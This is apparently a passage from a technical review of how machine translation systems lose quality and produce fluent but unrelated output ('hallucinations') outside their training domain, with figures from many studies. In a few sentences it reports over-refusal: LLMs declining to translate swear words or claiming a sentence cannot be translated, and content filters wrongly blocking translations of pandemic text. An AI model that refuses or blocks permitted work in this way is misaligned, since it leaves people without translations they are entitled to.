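| Law | 13% | 31% | 41% | 34% | 32% |
| Software | 6% | 19% | 38% | 67% | 27% |
| Subtitles | 5% | 28% | 18% | 32% | 16% |
| Koran | 3% | 11% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

The phrase-based systems keep the larger share in seven of the eight direct comparisons. In 2019 this is partly because they started from a lower score, since the phrase-based all-domain system was weaker than the neural one on every test set. Still, the table is a reason not to rely on the tie between 11.7 and 11.8 alone. It also suggests that the Transformer brought a real but limited improvement, mostly on law and software text.

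### Nearby and distant domains

How much quality a system loses depends heavily on how different the new text is from its training text. In Aharoni and Goldberg's results, the system trained on law keeps 41% of its quality on medical text and 20% on subtitles, while the medical system keeps 32% on law and 16% on subtitles. The smaller loss between law and medicine makes sense, because EU institutions produce both the legal and the drug-agency documents, in similar official prose.

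Aharoni and Goldberg also measured the distance between domains directly, by averaging BERT's sentence vectors for each domain and calculating how similar the averages were for each pair. The correlation between similarity and BLEU score was 0.81. That figure includes each domain paired with itself, where the similarity is perfect and the BLEU score is naturally high, so the correlation among different domains is probably weaker.

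Counting unknown words gives a cruder measure of distance. In Müller and colleagues' test sets, words missing from the medical training data made up 2% of the medical text, 9% of the law text and 18% to 20% of the other three. The low share for law fits the medical system's relatively good score there, but unknown words don't explain why the system scored 17.1 on software text and only 3.4 on subtitles, since software text had slightly more of them. Perhaps many of the unknown words in software text are names and commands that don't need translating.

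When domains are very close, the loss can be small. In *Domain Adaptive Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, Saunders, Stahlberg and colleagues (2019) trained separate Spanish–English systems on scientific publications about health and about biology. On biology texts, the health system scored 33.1 and the biology system 36.1. On health texts, the biology system scored 29.6 and the health system 35.9, though the biology system was trained on less than a quarter as many sentence pairs. Compared with a system trained on both subjects, the health system scored 89% as high on biology texts, and the biology system scored 83% as high on health texts.

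These figures are encouraging for a publisher that moves from one science to another, but much less so for a hospital. Both corpora consist of scientific publications, so the topic changes but the genre doesn't. A doctor's note differs from a leaflet in genre as well as topic.

The English–German systems in the same paper offer a contrast. One, trained on only 11,000 sentence pairs of software text, scored 39.6 on such text but 1.6 on news. Another, trained on 22.1 million pairs from a news translation contest, still scored 35.3 on the software test. It also did slightly better on TED talks than a system trained on talks (25.3 against 24.1). The paper treats "News" as a single domain, but the contest's data include ParaCrawl, a corpus collected from the web. The label therefore describes the text the system was meant to translate and gives little idea of how broad its training was.

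### Languages with only scripture or law

Developers of a German–English system don't have to train it on drug leaflets alone, and they can start from a pretrained model, although *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that fine-tuned LLMs also lose quality across these five domains. The experiment is much closer to real conditions for languages where nearly all the parallel text comes from one source.

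*Limitations of Religious Data and the Importance of the Target Domain* comes closest to repeating the older studies. It trained Transformers from scratch on about 30,000 Bible verses to translate between Guinea-Bissau Creole and either English or Portuguese. Depending on the direction of translation, the models scored between 19.5 and 23.6 BLEU on other Bible verses, between 2.4 and 4.6 on everyday sentences from a dictionary, and only 0.4 to 1.5 on *The Watchtower*, the magazine of the Jehovah's Witnesses. The magazine is also about religion, but its style is modern and informal.

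Adding the magazine to the training data left the average on dictionary sentences at a poor 4.2. The average rose to 11.9 with 600 dictionary sentences, each repeated five times, and some other small sources. The increase is a modest version of the all-domain control, because it shows that the dictionary sentences weren't impossible to translate.

Starting from a pretrained model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *From Priest to Doctor*, Marashian, Rice and colleagues (2024) used Bible text to fine-tune mBART, a model pretrained on 25 languages, to translate from English into languages it had not seen, such as Maltese and Polish. These languages have plenty of other text, but the researchers withheld it to imitate a language that has none. The model averaged 0.85 BLEU on government documents and 1.29 on medical text. It translated an instruction about when to use an eye ointment into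 a Maltese sentence about punishing a woman.

Translation quality can fall sharply even on another part of the same book. Setiawan, Merx and Lau (2026), in *Context Volume Drives Performance*, fine-tuned the multilingual model NLLB-200 on the New Testament in Dhao, an Indonesian language with fewer than 5,000 speakers, and tested it on 500 verses of Genesis. The share of English words missing from the training text rose from 8% to 26%, and the score fell from 25.2 to 7.7 on spBLEU, a version of BLEU that counts subword units.

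Other recent studies use chrF, which counts matching runs of characters and generally gives higher numbers than BLEU. For Limbum, a language of Cameroon, *Embedding Initialization for Unseen Low-resource Languages in Multilingual NMT* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on the New Testament scored 47.4 on New Testament text and 15.3 on dictionary entries. For Bhili, an Indian language, *Leveraging the Cross-Domain & Cross-Linguistic Corpus for Low Resource NMT* (2025) reports that a model fine-tuned on government text scored 60.1 on government text and 33.4 on school textbooks. The paper also found that models transferred better between more similar domains, as in the German–English experiments.

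Romansh is the clearest case of a language whose available data is mainly legal. Müller and colleagues trained a German–Romansh Transformer on legal text. It scored 52.5 on legal text and 18.9 on blog posts, while a phrase-based system scored 45.2 and 15.5. They did not train a comparison system on all domains for this language pair, so it is unclear how much of the drop occurred because blog posts are harder to translate in general.

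Later work suggests that general Romansh text isn't especially hard to translate into. For *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) collected Romansh web pages, news and schoolbooks, and had an LLM translate them into German to make new sentence pairs. A version of NLLB-200 fine-tuned on this broader data scored 48.4 on a mixture of literature, news, social media and speech in Rumantsch Grischun, the standard written form. Gemini 3 Pro, a general LLM from Google, scored 45.3. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 18.9 on blog posts because the test texts differ, but a Romansh speaker today has much better options than a system trained on legislation.

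For Mizo, spoken by about 830,000 people in India, the shift is in the opposite direction, from religious and web text to law. *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation* (Singh, Boyshana and colleagues, 2026) tested NLLB-200 on court judgments. The model scored 20.3 BLEU as released and 27.5 after fine-tuning on 11,522 legal sentence pairs. The paper didn't test the fine-tuned model on everyday Mizo, so it is unknown whether the gain came with worse everyday translation.

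### What the scores can't show

BLEU pools matching words over a whole test set, so a retention ratio of 32% doesn't mean that a third of the sentences are right. The same score of 18.3 could come from a system that translates some sentences well and invents the rest, or from one that translates every sentence badly. These systems pose very different risks to a patient, especially if the good sentences lead the reader to trust the others.

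The apparent size of the loss also depends on the measure. On Genesis, Setiawan and colleagues' model kept only 30% of its in-domain spBLEU score but 75% of its score on chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. This is partly because chrF++ has a high floor. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers say had no knowledge of Dhao, still scored 18.8 on it. If scores are measured from that floor, the fine-tuned model kept only about half of its in-domain advantage.

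A system can get part of its score by copying English words that appear in the reference translation. In Singh and colleagues' corpus, 55% of the words in the human Mizo translations also occur in the English vocabulary, because legal Mizo uses English terms such as "court" and "magistrate". Even after fine-tuning, the model scored 34.1 on test sentences chosen for their abbreviations but only 19.7 on those chosen for their legal terms, where a mistake could matter most.

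When BLEU scores are very low, an increase may make little difference to a reader. In the Guinea-Bissau Creole study, 600 dictionary sentences raised the average score from 4.2 to nearly 10, but a native speaker who rated a small sample found the translations hardly more accurate or fluent.

BLEU does not distinguish a clumsy translation from a fluent one unrelated to the source. Müller and colleagues warn that automatic scores alone can be misleading for this reason. Their phrase-based and neural medical systems had almost the same average BLEU score out of domain, but when the researchers rated the translations by hand, the phrase-based ones were more adequate and the neural ones more fluent.

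## Fluent translations unrelated to the source

Koehn and Knowles gave the film subtitle "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") to every system in their 2017 experiment. The systems trained on subtitles and those trained on all five corpora translated it correctly. The other eight produced the following.

| Trained on | Neural system | Phrase-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Switches to paused. | To Schaue by itself. |
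| Koran | Take heed of your own souls. | And you see. |
| Medical | EMEA / MB / 049 / 01-EN-Final Work progamme for 2002 | Schaue by dich around. |
| Law | Sughum gravecorn. | In order to implement dich Schaue. |

Three of the four phrase-based outputs still contain German words, so a reader who knows no German can see that something went wrong. The exception, "And you see", is readable English and is at least about looking. Among the neural outputs, "Switches to paused" could come from a software manual and "Take heed of your own souls" from scripture. Koehn and Knowles worried particularly about people who use machine translation to get the gist of a foreign text, since they would have no reason to doubt such sentences.

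### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a translation that is at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. "Switches to paused" qualifies. "Sughum gravecorn" doesn't, because it isn't English, though it is just as useless. The table below compares hallucination with four other failures on the same German sentence. (The examples of mistranslation, omission and wrong language are made up.)

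| Failure | Output | What is wrong | Can a reader without German notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | Look behind you. | Part of the source has the wrong meaning | Rarely |
| Omission | Look. | Part of the source is missing | Rarely |
| Untranslated words | Schaue by dich around. | German words remain | Yes |
| Wrong language | Regarde autour de toi. | The translation is correct, but in French | Yes |
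| Hallucination | Switches to paused. | Nothing in it comes from the source | Only if it seems out of place |

Researchers define hallucination differently. Müller and colleagues counted as a hallucination every translation they had rated inadequate and at least partly fluent, which could include a very bad mistranslation. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues) defines a hallucination as a translation that contains information completely unrelated to the input, so one invented clause in an otherwise good translation could be enough. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the still broader description "fluent yet unfaithful" for a dataset of 350,959 samples in which professional translators marked the faulty passages.

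The broadest use of "hallucination" includes errors that most translators would call mistranslations. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala into English, creates some of its artificial hallucinations by swapping names and altering numbers. A translated leaflet with "ten tablets" where the original has "one" would therefore contain a hallucination. That error may be more dangerous than an unrelated sentence about paused software, but it changes only one detail of the source. Hallucination rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers define hallucination the same way.

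### The count for the medical systems

Müller and colleagues counted the hallucinations of their two medical systems from the main author's blind ratings of 100 sentences per domain.

| | Neural | Phrase-based | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, in-domain | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Hallucinations, out-of-domain | 35% | 4% | 2% |
| Inadequate translations, out-of-domain | 84% | 57% | not given |

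The out-of-domain rates come from 400 translations per system across four test sets, so they correspond to roughly 140 hallucinations from the neural system and 16 from the phrase-based one. Chance can't plausibly explain a gap that large. The in-domain difference is one sentence in 100, which is too small to be meaningful.

The 2% rate for the human references is a rough measure of the noise in the ratings. Professional or volunteer translators presumably don't invent 2% of their sentences, so some of these cases must be very free translations, sentences that the corpus pairs with the wrong translation, or mistakes by the rater. The phrase-based system's 4% is therefore not far above the noise. The blinding can't have been perfect either, because leftover German words strongly suggest that a translation came from the phrase-based system. But only an extraordinary bias could turn similar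 rates into 35% and 4%.

The phrase-based system also failed often, with 57% of its out-of-domain translations inadequate. If the percentages cover the same sentences, about one in 14 of these inadequate translations was at least partly fluent, against two in five for the neural system. More than half of the neural system's inadequate translations would then have read badly, giving a reader some warning. On the Koran, the rater found 36% of the neural translations fluent and 2% of the phrase-based ones.

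The two systems' nearly equal BLEU scores did not reflect this difference, because BLEU treats an untranslated German word and an invented English one alike. "Schaue by dich around" shares one word with "Look around you" and "Switches to paused" shares none, but both score zero on their own because neither contains a matching pair of consecutive words.

The phrase-based system probably got a few words right in most sentences of the test set, while the neural system translated some sentences well and scored almost nothing on the rest. That would explain why the two systems had equal scores but such different adequacy ratings.

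### Detached, oscillatory and triggered output

Later researchers classified hallucinations by form and trigger. *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) calls a hallucination natural if it occurs on an unaltered source sentence, and distinguishes two forms.

- **Detached** output is fluent but completely inadequate. In their example, a German sentence about the need for more rigorous controls became "blood alone moves the wheel of history", followed by a remark on the privilege of fighting.
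- **Oscillatory** output repeats the same phrases. A sentence about a factory reaching an output of 30 million pizzas in 1995 became a rambling one that mentioned the US three times and used "has been" over and over.

Both examples come from an experiment in which the researchers added mismatched sentence pairs to some of the training data, so they illustrate the two forms but do not show how common they are. Earlier work also counted translations that are merely too short or that copy the source as hallucinations, but Raunak and colleagues exclude them. Their definition of a natural hallucination would still include "Sughum gravecorn", because it requires only that the translation be severely inadequate, "fluent or otherwise".

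Fluent output unrelated to the source is more dangerous to a reader than repetitive output. Most people will suspect a fault when the same phrase appears four times in a sentence, but the line about blood and history is good English, so they have less reason to doubt it.

A hallucination under perturbation is one that a small change to the source triggers. To find them, Raunak and colleagues first translated a sentence and checked that the result had some overlap with the reference. They put one common word or punctuation mark in front of the source and translated it again. If the new translation had almost nothing in common with the first, they counted it as a hallucination. They tried 30 additions on each sentence. One of 100 randomly chosen training sentences produced a hallucination, compared with 51 of the 100 training sentences that the system had most nearly memorised.

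In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of test with misspellings, wrong capitals and inserted words, translating from English into 31 languages. The average hallucination rate was below 0.3% for every model. On the languages with the most training data, four of the five models never hallucinated, and the other, a small model, had a rate of 0.02%. For a later version of the paper, they had people check more than 200 translations, and over 85% of the hallucinations that the software had detected contained content detached from the source.

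More worryingly, the quality of the original translation was nearly useless for predicting which sentences would fail (the correlation was between −0.03 and −0.01). All the sentences had passed a quality threshold before the change, so a hospital that tests a system only on clean, correctly spelled sentences could miss this problem.

### Rates in large multilingual models

Too little training data can cause a system to hallucinate, even if the data isn't from one narrow field. When Koehn and Knowles trained an English–Spanish system on fewer than 400,000 words, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body and self-determination. With about 12 million words, the translation was correct. This also matters for multilingual models, since some of their languages have very little parallel text.

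Guerreiro and colleagues studied M2M-100, a family of Meta translation models for 100 languages, trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web. They used the models to translate Wikipedia text between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. The table gives average hallucination rates for language pairs grouped by amount of training data, with the median for low-resource pairs in brackets.

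| Model size | Low-resource | Medium-resource | High-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| 1.2 billion | 12.5% (1.4%) | 0.11% | 0.01% |
| 12 billion | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% | 0% |

The medians are far below the averages, so a few languages account for most of the hallucinations. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on the language, and the 11% average describes hardly any language well. Making the model nearly 30 times larger helped only modestly where data was scarce. A much smaller model of 330 million parameters, derived from the largest one and trained on data spread evenly over the languages, had an average hallucination rate of 2.4% on the same low-resource pairs.

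Software produced these counts, mainly by estimating how much the source sentence had influenced each translation. The researchers set the software's threshold using the lowest-scoring 0.02% of translations on high-resource test data, which partly explains the tiny rates in the last column. The difference between the first and last columns is much too large to result from this choice of threshold.

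Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English than into it, at 3.2% against 2.5% for the largest model and 6.2% against 1.8% for the smallest. Doctors and emergency services in English-speaking countries need translations out of English to give instructions, and they often can't read the result. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language, and the researchers found exact copies of such output in the web data used to train the models.

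Hallucination rates were not consistently higher on medical text. Guerreiro and colleagues compared Wikipedia text with Covid-19 material in 18 translation directions. On the low-resource pairs, the largest model hallucinated on 1.0% of the Wikipedia sentences and 0.6% of the medical ones. On the medium-resource pairs, the two smaller M2M models hallucinated more often on medical text, but by less than 0.1 percentage points.

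This differs sharply from the 35% in Müller and colleagues' experiment. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that medical text differs little from these models' training data, because billions of web sentences cover so many domains. If they are right, specialist vocabulary isn't the main problem, and a broadly trained model avoids much of the risk of a narrowly trained one. But the Covid-19 material is edited prose, such as papers and news articles, so it provides little evidence about the abbreviated notes a doctor types in a hurry.

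### How large language models fail

An LLM translates when instructed to, so it can also fail by not following the instruction. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, many of its worst outputs were in the wrong language, contained extra text or were failed attempts, such as a statement that an English sentence couldn't be translated into Vietnamese. Almost all of these failures disappeared when the researchers repeated the request.

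*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts untranslated text, output in the wrong language, invented additions and repetition as hallucinations. The first two don't fit the definition used here, and readers can usually spot them. Invented additions are harder to notice. In one example, the English source says that somebody "got" a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese translation adds that they bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

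On Wu and colleagues' benchmark, 17 LLMs had hallucination rates from 33% to 84%. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the benchmark contains only sentences on which an LLM had already hallucinated. To build it, the researchers had four LLMs translate about 4 million English sentences, producing 16 million translations. Three other LLMs flagged possible hallucinations, and linguists checked them. The final benchmark has 5,435 cases, or about one for every 3,000 translations.

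In the unselected data, the rate was highest, at about 0.24%, for texts under 50 characters. It was lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters and rose again for longer ones. All 11 target languages are well resourced, so these low rates don't carry over to languages such as Dinka. The ranking of the models also calls for some caution, because two of the three LLMs that judged the output, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were among the three models with the lowest rates.

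Wu and colleagues also tested leading LLMs on older benchmarks, which researchers had built largely from the hallucinations of earlier neural systems, and found hallucination rates near zero. This is good evidence that the 35% figure from 2019 shouldn't be applied to a modern LLM, at least in a major language and without further specialisation.

The errors that remain are often smaller and harder to notice. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, examined unwanted additions in commercial LLM translation and graded them by how far they depart from the source. The outputs furthest from the source repeat text endlessly, such as the Italian for "wait". The next grade covers outputs with almost no translation, including refusals to translate swear words. Others contain a correct translation plus a phrase like "Translation into Italian:". The mildest grade is a translation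 that is right except for a word or two.

Their main example of this last grade is a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program". The Dutch translation names North Korea, which the English sentence doesn't mention. This error is hard to catch because the guess is plausible. A sentence about kidneys looks absurd in a film subtitle, whereas "North Korea" fits the context but could be false if the original was about another country.

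Some additions improve a translation. Vasileva and Sim describe an Italian translation that turns the British abbreviation "A&E" into the Italian for "emergency room", and another that makes clear that "Al's" is a shop. Human translators do this too. Extra words aren't proof of an error, so someone has to judge whether the source and its context support them. The paper's test sets consist largely of cases that staff or customers reported, or that the researchers selected or constructed, so they can't be used to estimate how often harmful additions occur.

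Newer models still fail on a large scale in languages with very little data. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems on Covid-19 text in 36 languages. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 53.2 BLEU when translating from Spanish into English, but 5.4 from Dinka, a language of South Sudan. Google Translate scored 14.3 from Dinka. Some systems scored below 5 when translating into some low-resource languages, including Dinka, and the researchers attribute scores this low to hallucination when the system is an LLM.

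A low score alone can't prove that, but other failures in the study are unambiguous. When asked to translate into Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced all their output in Sorani, another form of Kurdish usually written in a different alphabet. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some translations of the pandemic text.

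## Why narrow training causes these failures, and what other training achieves

Müller and colleagues measured a hallucination rate of 35% in a standard network with more than a million training pairs, so an unusual design or a tiny corpus can't explain it. Researchers have blamed unknown words, a decoder that can ignore the source, a mismatch between training and use, and faults in the training data. Each probably contributes, but remedies aimed at them help far less than broader training data does.

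### Unknown words

Out-of-domain text contains many words that never occurred in training, but these words can't be the main problem. In the earlier comparison of domains, the medical system did far better on software text than on subtitles, although software text has slightly more unknown words.

The phrase-based system's results are further evidence against this explanation. It had the same training data, and therefore the same unknown words, but beat the neural system by 4.3 points on software text. Müller and colleagues conclude that the neural system's weakness is partly due to the type of model.

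Unknown words still cause some errors. One German test sentence says that production in Turkey amounts to 1.3% of Chinese production. The medical system wrote "the production in slkei is 1.3% of a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell". "Slkei" is presumably a failed attempt at "Türkei", a word that rarely appears in drug documents. The hamster error has a different cause, since the system translated "Chinese" correctly but then completed the name of a cell line that drug makers use to produce proteins.

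A larger vocabulary doesn't solve the problem either. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami fine-tuned a general model on specialist text, and its score on general text fell most when the subwords and vocabulary came only from the specialist corpus. But the score still fell from 33.9 to 15.1 with the original subwords and a vocabulary from both corpora.

### A decoder that can neglect the source

Unlike a phrase-based system, a neural decoder doesn't have to account for every source word. In a corpus of drug documents, "hamster ovary cell" follows "Chinese" so predictably that the decoder can produce it without using the source.

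This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two methods' hallucination rates, 35% and 4%. It can't explain all of it, because the neural decoder has no coverage requirement on medical text either, and it hallucinated on only 2% of sentences there. Something about out-of-domain sentences must make the decoder more likely to produce output that doesn't match the source.

### Exposure bias

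During training, the decoder predicts each word from the correct previous words. In use, it continues from its own words, including any wrong ones. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) tests whether it contributes to hallucination.

The mismatch comes from the standard likelihood objective. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to minimise

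$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\in D}\;\sum_{t}-\log P(y_t\mid \mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}_{<t};\theta)$$

D is the parallel corpus, and y with the subscript "<t" is the words of the human translation before position t. The sum rewards the system for making each word of the human translation probable, given the source and the correct words before it. It includes no cases where the earlier words are wrong, so the system gets no practice recovering from a mistake.

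Minimum-risk training instead scores whole sentences that the system produces itself:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde{\mathbf{y}}}P(\tilde{\mathbf{y}}\mid\mathbf{x};\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde{\mathbf{y}},\mathbf{y})$$

Here ỹ is a candidate translation and Δ is its loss, which Wang and Sennrich set to 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score (on a scale of 0 to 1). The risk is the average loss of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

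Suppose a leaflet sentence has only two candidate translations. A good one has a probability of 0.6 and a loss of 0.2, and an unrelated warning about driving has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 1. The risk is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.52. If training raises the probability of the good translation to 0.9, the risk falls to 0.28. A real system has too many candidates to include them all, so Wang and Sennrich sampled four per sentence and rescaled the four probabilities to sum to 1.

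They trained a Transformer on Müller and colleagues' medical corpus with the likelihood objective, then continued with minimum-risk training. Two native German speakers rated 500 out-of-domain translations from each system. Hallucinations fell from 33% to 26%, and the average out-of-domain BLEU score rose from 11.2 to 12.0. The in-domain score went from 58.9 to 58.8, so an in-domain test would have shown no benefit.

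Minimum-risk training turned some hallucinations into correct translations and others into visible failures. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him"), the standard system produced "Do not pass it", and the minimum-risk system produced "We have found it". For a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth, the standard system produced "Do not drive or use machines". The minimum-risk system produced "Do not apply to dleugner", which ends with a fragment of the German word for "denier". Wang and Sennrich prefer this to a complete hallucination because, although it is just as useless as a translation, a reader can see that something went wrong.

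The drop from 33% to 26% removes about a fifth of the hallucinations. The other four-fifths would need a different explanation if minimum-risk training had eliminated exposure bias completely, but it may not have. The system was trained only on its own translations of medical sentences, and it probably makes different kinds of mistakes on film subtitles. Reduced exposure bias also may not be the reason for the improvement, because minimum-risk training both lets the system continue from its own words and replaces a word-by-word objective with a score for the whole sentence.

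### Word probabilities after a wrong start

Wang and Sennrich then looked at how a hallucination survives inside the system. Their test had four steps.

1. They took out-of-domain German sentences with their human English translations.
2. For each one they chose a distractor, a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set.
3. They gave the system the German sentence and computed the probability of each word of the human translation, given the words before it. They did the same for the distractor.
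4. They averaged the probabilities at each word position across all the sentences.

The standard system gave the human translation clearly higher word probabilities than the distractors only at the first few positions. After that, the probabilities were nearly the same, although the distractors were unrelated to the German source. So if the decoder begins with the wrong words, the later ones are unlikely to lower the sentence's score much. Minimum-risk training widened the gap between the human translations and the distractors.

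On medical source sentences, the later positions looked similar, but the correct opening words were much more probable than a distractor's. Hallucinations therefore rarely start in-domain, and the system's excessive reliance on its own previous words does little harm there.

The comparison somewhat favours the distractors, because they are medical sentences, which this decoder can predict well from their opening words, whereas the human translations contain film dialogue and scripture. The similar probabilities must reflect the system's familiarity with medical English as well as the weak influence of the source. But the same bias exists in actual use, where a familiar medical sentence competes with an unfamiliar correct translation.

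### Why a wider search finds more hallucinations

The same probabilities help explain why translations can get worse when beam search keeps more candidates. In an invented example, the correct translation starts with a word of probability 0.30 and a hallucination starts with one of 0.05. Greedy search drops the hallucination immediately. But if each later word of the hallucination is 1.2 times as probable as its counterpart, the hallucination becomes more probable than the correct translation after ten more words, because 1.2 to the tenth power is about 6.2, which outweighs the initial factor of 6. A wide beam is more likely to keep the hallucination long enough for that to happen.

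Wang and Sennrich's results fit this account. The table gives the out-of-domain BLEU score, with the hallucination rate in brackets.

| Training | Beam of 1 (greedy) | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 10.6 (27%) | 11.2 (33%) | 9.4 (39%) |
| Likelihood, then minimum-risk | 11.3 (24%) | 12.0 (26%) | 10.9 (32%) |

The hallucination rates for beams of 1 and 50 come from 200 translations per system. Differences of a few points could therefore be chance, but the rise from 27% to 39% is unlikely to be. In the table, a beam of 4 gives a better BLEU score than greedy search but apparently more hallucinations, so someone who tunes the beam by BLEU alone may choose a more dangerous setting.

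### How much the source contributes

Word probabilities are only indirect evidence that a system relies too much on its own earlier words. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the reliance itself. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the word the system predicts. It passes that score back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the neurons that contributed and keeping the total constant. In the end, every source word and every previous target word has a share. At each position t, the shares satisfy

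$$R_t(\text{source})+R_t(\text{target})=1$$

Researchers trained English–French systems on general text and made them continue translations from the beginnings of unrelated French sentences. Even one unrelated word greatly reduced the source sentence's share of the influence on predictions at every later position. The source's share was larger with minimum-risk training than with the standard objective.

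A simpler change also raised the source's share, but had a weaker effect. Voita and colleagues kept the standard objective and replaced 10% of the words on the French side with random ones during training, so the decoder sometimes had to continue from wrong words. Replacing words on the English side lowered the source's share. The French-side result makes exposure bias a more convincing cause, because this method doesn't introduce a whole-sentence score.

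Unrelated openings supplied by a researcher may not behave like a system's own hallucinations, so Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) applied the same measurement to real hallucinations in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*. They altered English sentences with misspellings, capital letters or an inserted word, and collected 2,200 cases in which a previously good Chinese translation turned into unrelated text. The source's share was slightly higher (by about 0.1) in the hallucinations than in the good translations, the opposite of what Voita and colleagues' results had suggested.

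The change was in the pattern of source contributions. In the hallucinations, a few source words, especially those near the beginning, supplied most of the influence. Their shares also stayed almost the same from one output word to the next, whereas in a good translation the influential words change as the sentence progresses. Xu and colleagues found that these patterns also helped identify hallucinations on unaltered out-of-domain text, including EU law. The source therefore still affects a hallucinating decoder's output, but the decoder no longer works through the source sentence.

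The patterns didn't identify every hallucination. For one EU sentence about goods sent for exhibition, the system produced unrelated text without showing the patterns. Xu and colleagues attribute cases like this to a long mistranslated stretch with rare or unseen words. Such words may therefore be a separate cause of hallucination, even if they aren't the usual one.

More recent work on large language models suggests a similar distinction between how an error starts and how it spreads. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) took 111 wrong answers to factual questions, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%, but substituting a different wrong fact reduced it about as much. When asked for the fact on its own, the models got it right in only 2 of the 111 cases.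 The early errors did affect what followed, but the models had made most of them because they didn't know the answer.

These were not translation tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. If narrow translation systems behave similarly, a system starts a sentence about kidneys because it has learned too little everyday German, then continues it because of exposure bias.

### Memorised and mismatched training sentences

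Raunak and colleagues proposed that some causes of hallucination lie in the training data. As the previous section described, a system was far more likely to hallucinate after a small change to a source sentence if it had memorised that sentence. Memorisation could matter a great deal for drug documents, because they repeat standard sentences. Raunak and colleagues left open whether out-of-domain sentences cause hallucinations for the same reason.

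They did show that mismatched sentence pairs can cause hallucinations. They added 21,000 such pairs, arranged in different ways, to a German–English corpus of 160,000 pairs from TED talks, and tested the systems on 21 sentences. When many German sentences shared the same few unrelated English translations, the system hallucinated on 43% of the test sentences and copied an English sentence from the training data on 38%. When a few German sentences each had many unrelated translations, the output for those sentences was repetitive 76% of the time. Without the added pairs, the system did not hallucinate on any test sentence.

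These two systems scored 33.3 and 34.0 BLEU on ordinary TED talks, close to the clean system's 33.7, so a developer who checked only that score would miss the problem. Still, mismatched pairs can't easily explain why the same medical system hallucinates on 2% of medical sentences and 35% of sentences from other domains, unless out-of-domain text somehow triggers their effect.

### Remedies that use the same corpus

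Müller and colleagues tested four training methods meant to make a narrowly trained system follow the source more closely without adding any new text.

- **Reconstruction** makes the system translate a German sentence into English during training and then recover the German from its own translation. English about kidneys contains no information from which to recover "be subtle about it", so a hallucination increases the training loss.
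- **Noisy-channel reranking** chooses among 50 finished candidates. It combines three probabilities: that of the English given the German, that of the German given the English, and that of the English sentence on its own.
- **Subword regularisation** cuts the training words into different subword units each time the system goes through the corpus, so that the system doesn't depend on one way of splitting them.
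- **Distillation** trains a second system of the same design on the first system's translations instead of the human ones.

The formula for reranking is

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y})=p(\mathbf{y}\mid\mathbf{x})^{\lambda_1}\,p(\mathbf{x}\mid\mathbf{y})^{\lambda_2}\,p(\mathbf{y})^{\lambda_3}$$

The exponents set the weight of each probability. For the reconstruction system, the best weights on medical text were 0.6, 0.32 and 0.08. The middle term should penalise hallucinations, since a German sentence about subtlety is very improbable given a sentence about kidneys. But reranking can't help if all 50 candidates are bad, and Müller and colleagues suspect that the candidates were too similar. Choosing the weights on out-of-domain text instead of medical text would have added another 0.5 to 1 BLEU point, but a developer can't do that for a domain nobody has anticipated.

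In *Progressive Translation*, Wang, Liu and Lam (2023) tried to teach the system more explicit steps. For "Das ist sie", their system learns to produce a word-for-word version ("That is she"), a reordered version ("That she is") and the proper translation ("There she is"). A mistake in an early version could cause mistakes in later ones, so they train the system on all six possible orders of the three versions. In use, the system translates the sentence in each order and chooses the translation most similar to the others. This is slower because the system has to produce six outputs, each about three times as long as usual.

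The table compares the methods on the German–English medical task.

| Experiment | Method | In-domain BLEU | Out-of-domain BLEU | Out-of-domain hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | None | 61.5 | 11.7 | 35% |
| | Subword regularisation | 61.4 | 11.2 | 37% |
| | Distillation | 61.1 | 13.1 | 33% |
| | Reconstruction | 61.5 | 12.5 | 29% |
| | Reconstruction and reranking | 62.8 | 13.0 | Not rated |
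| Wang and Sennrich | None | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| | Minimum-risk training | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |
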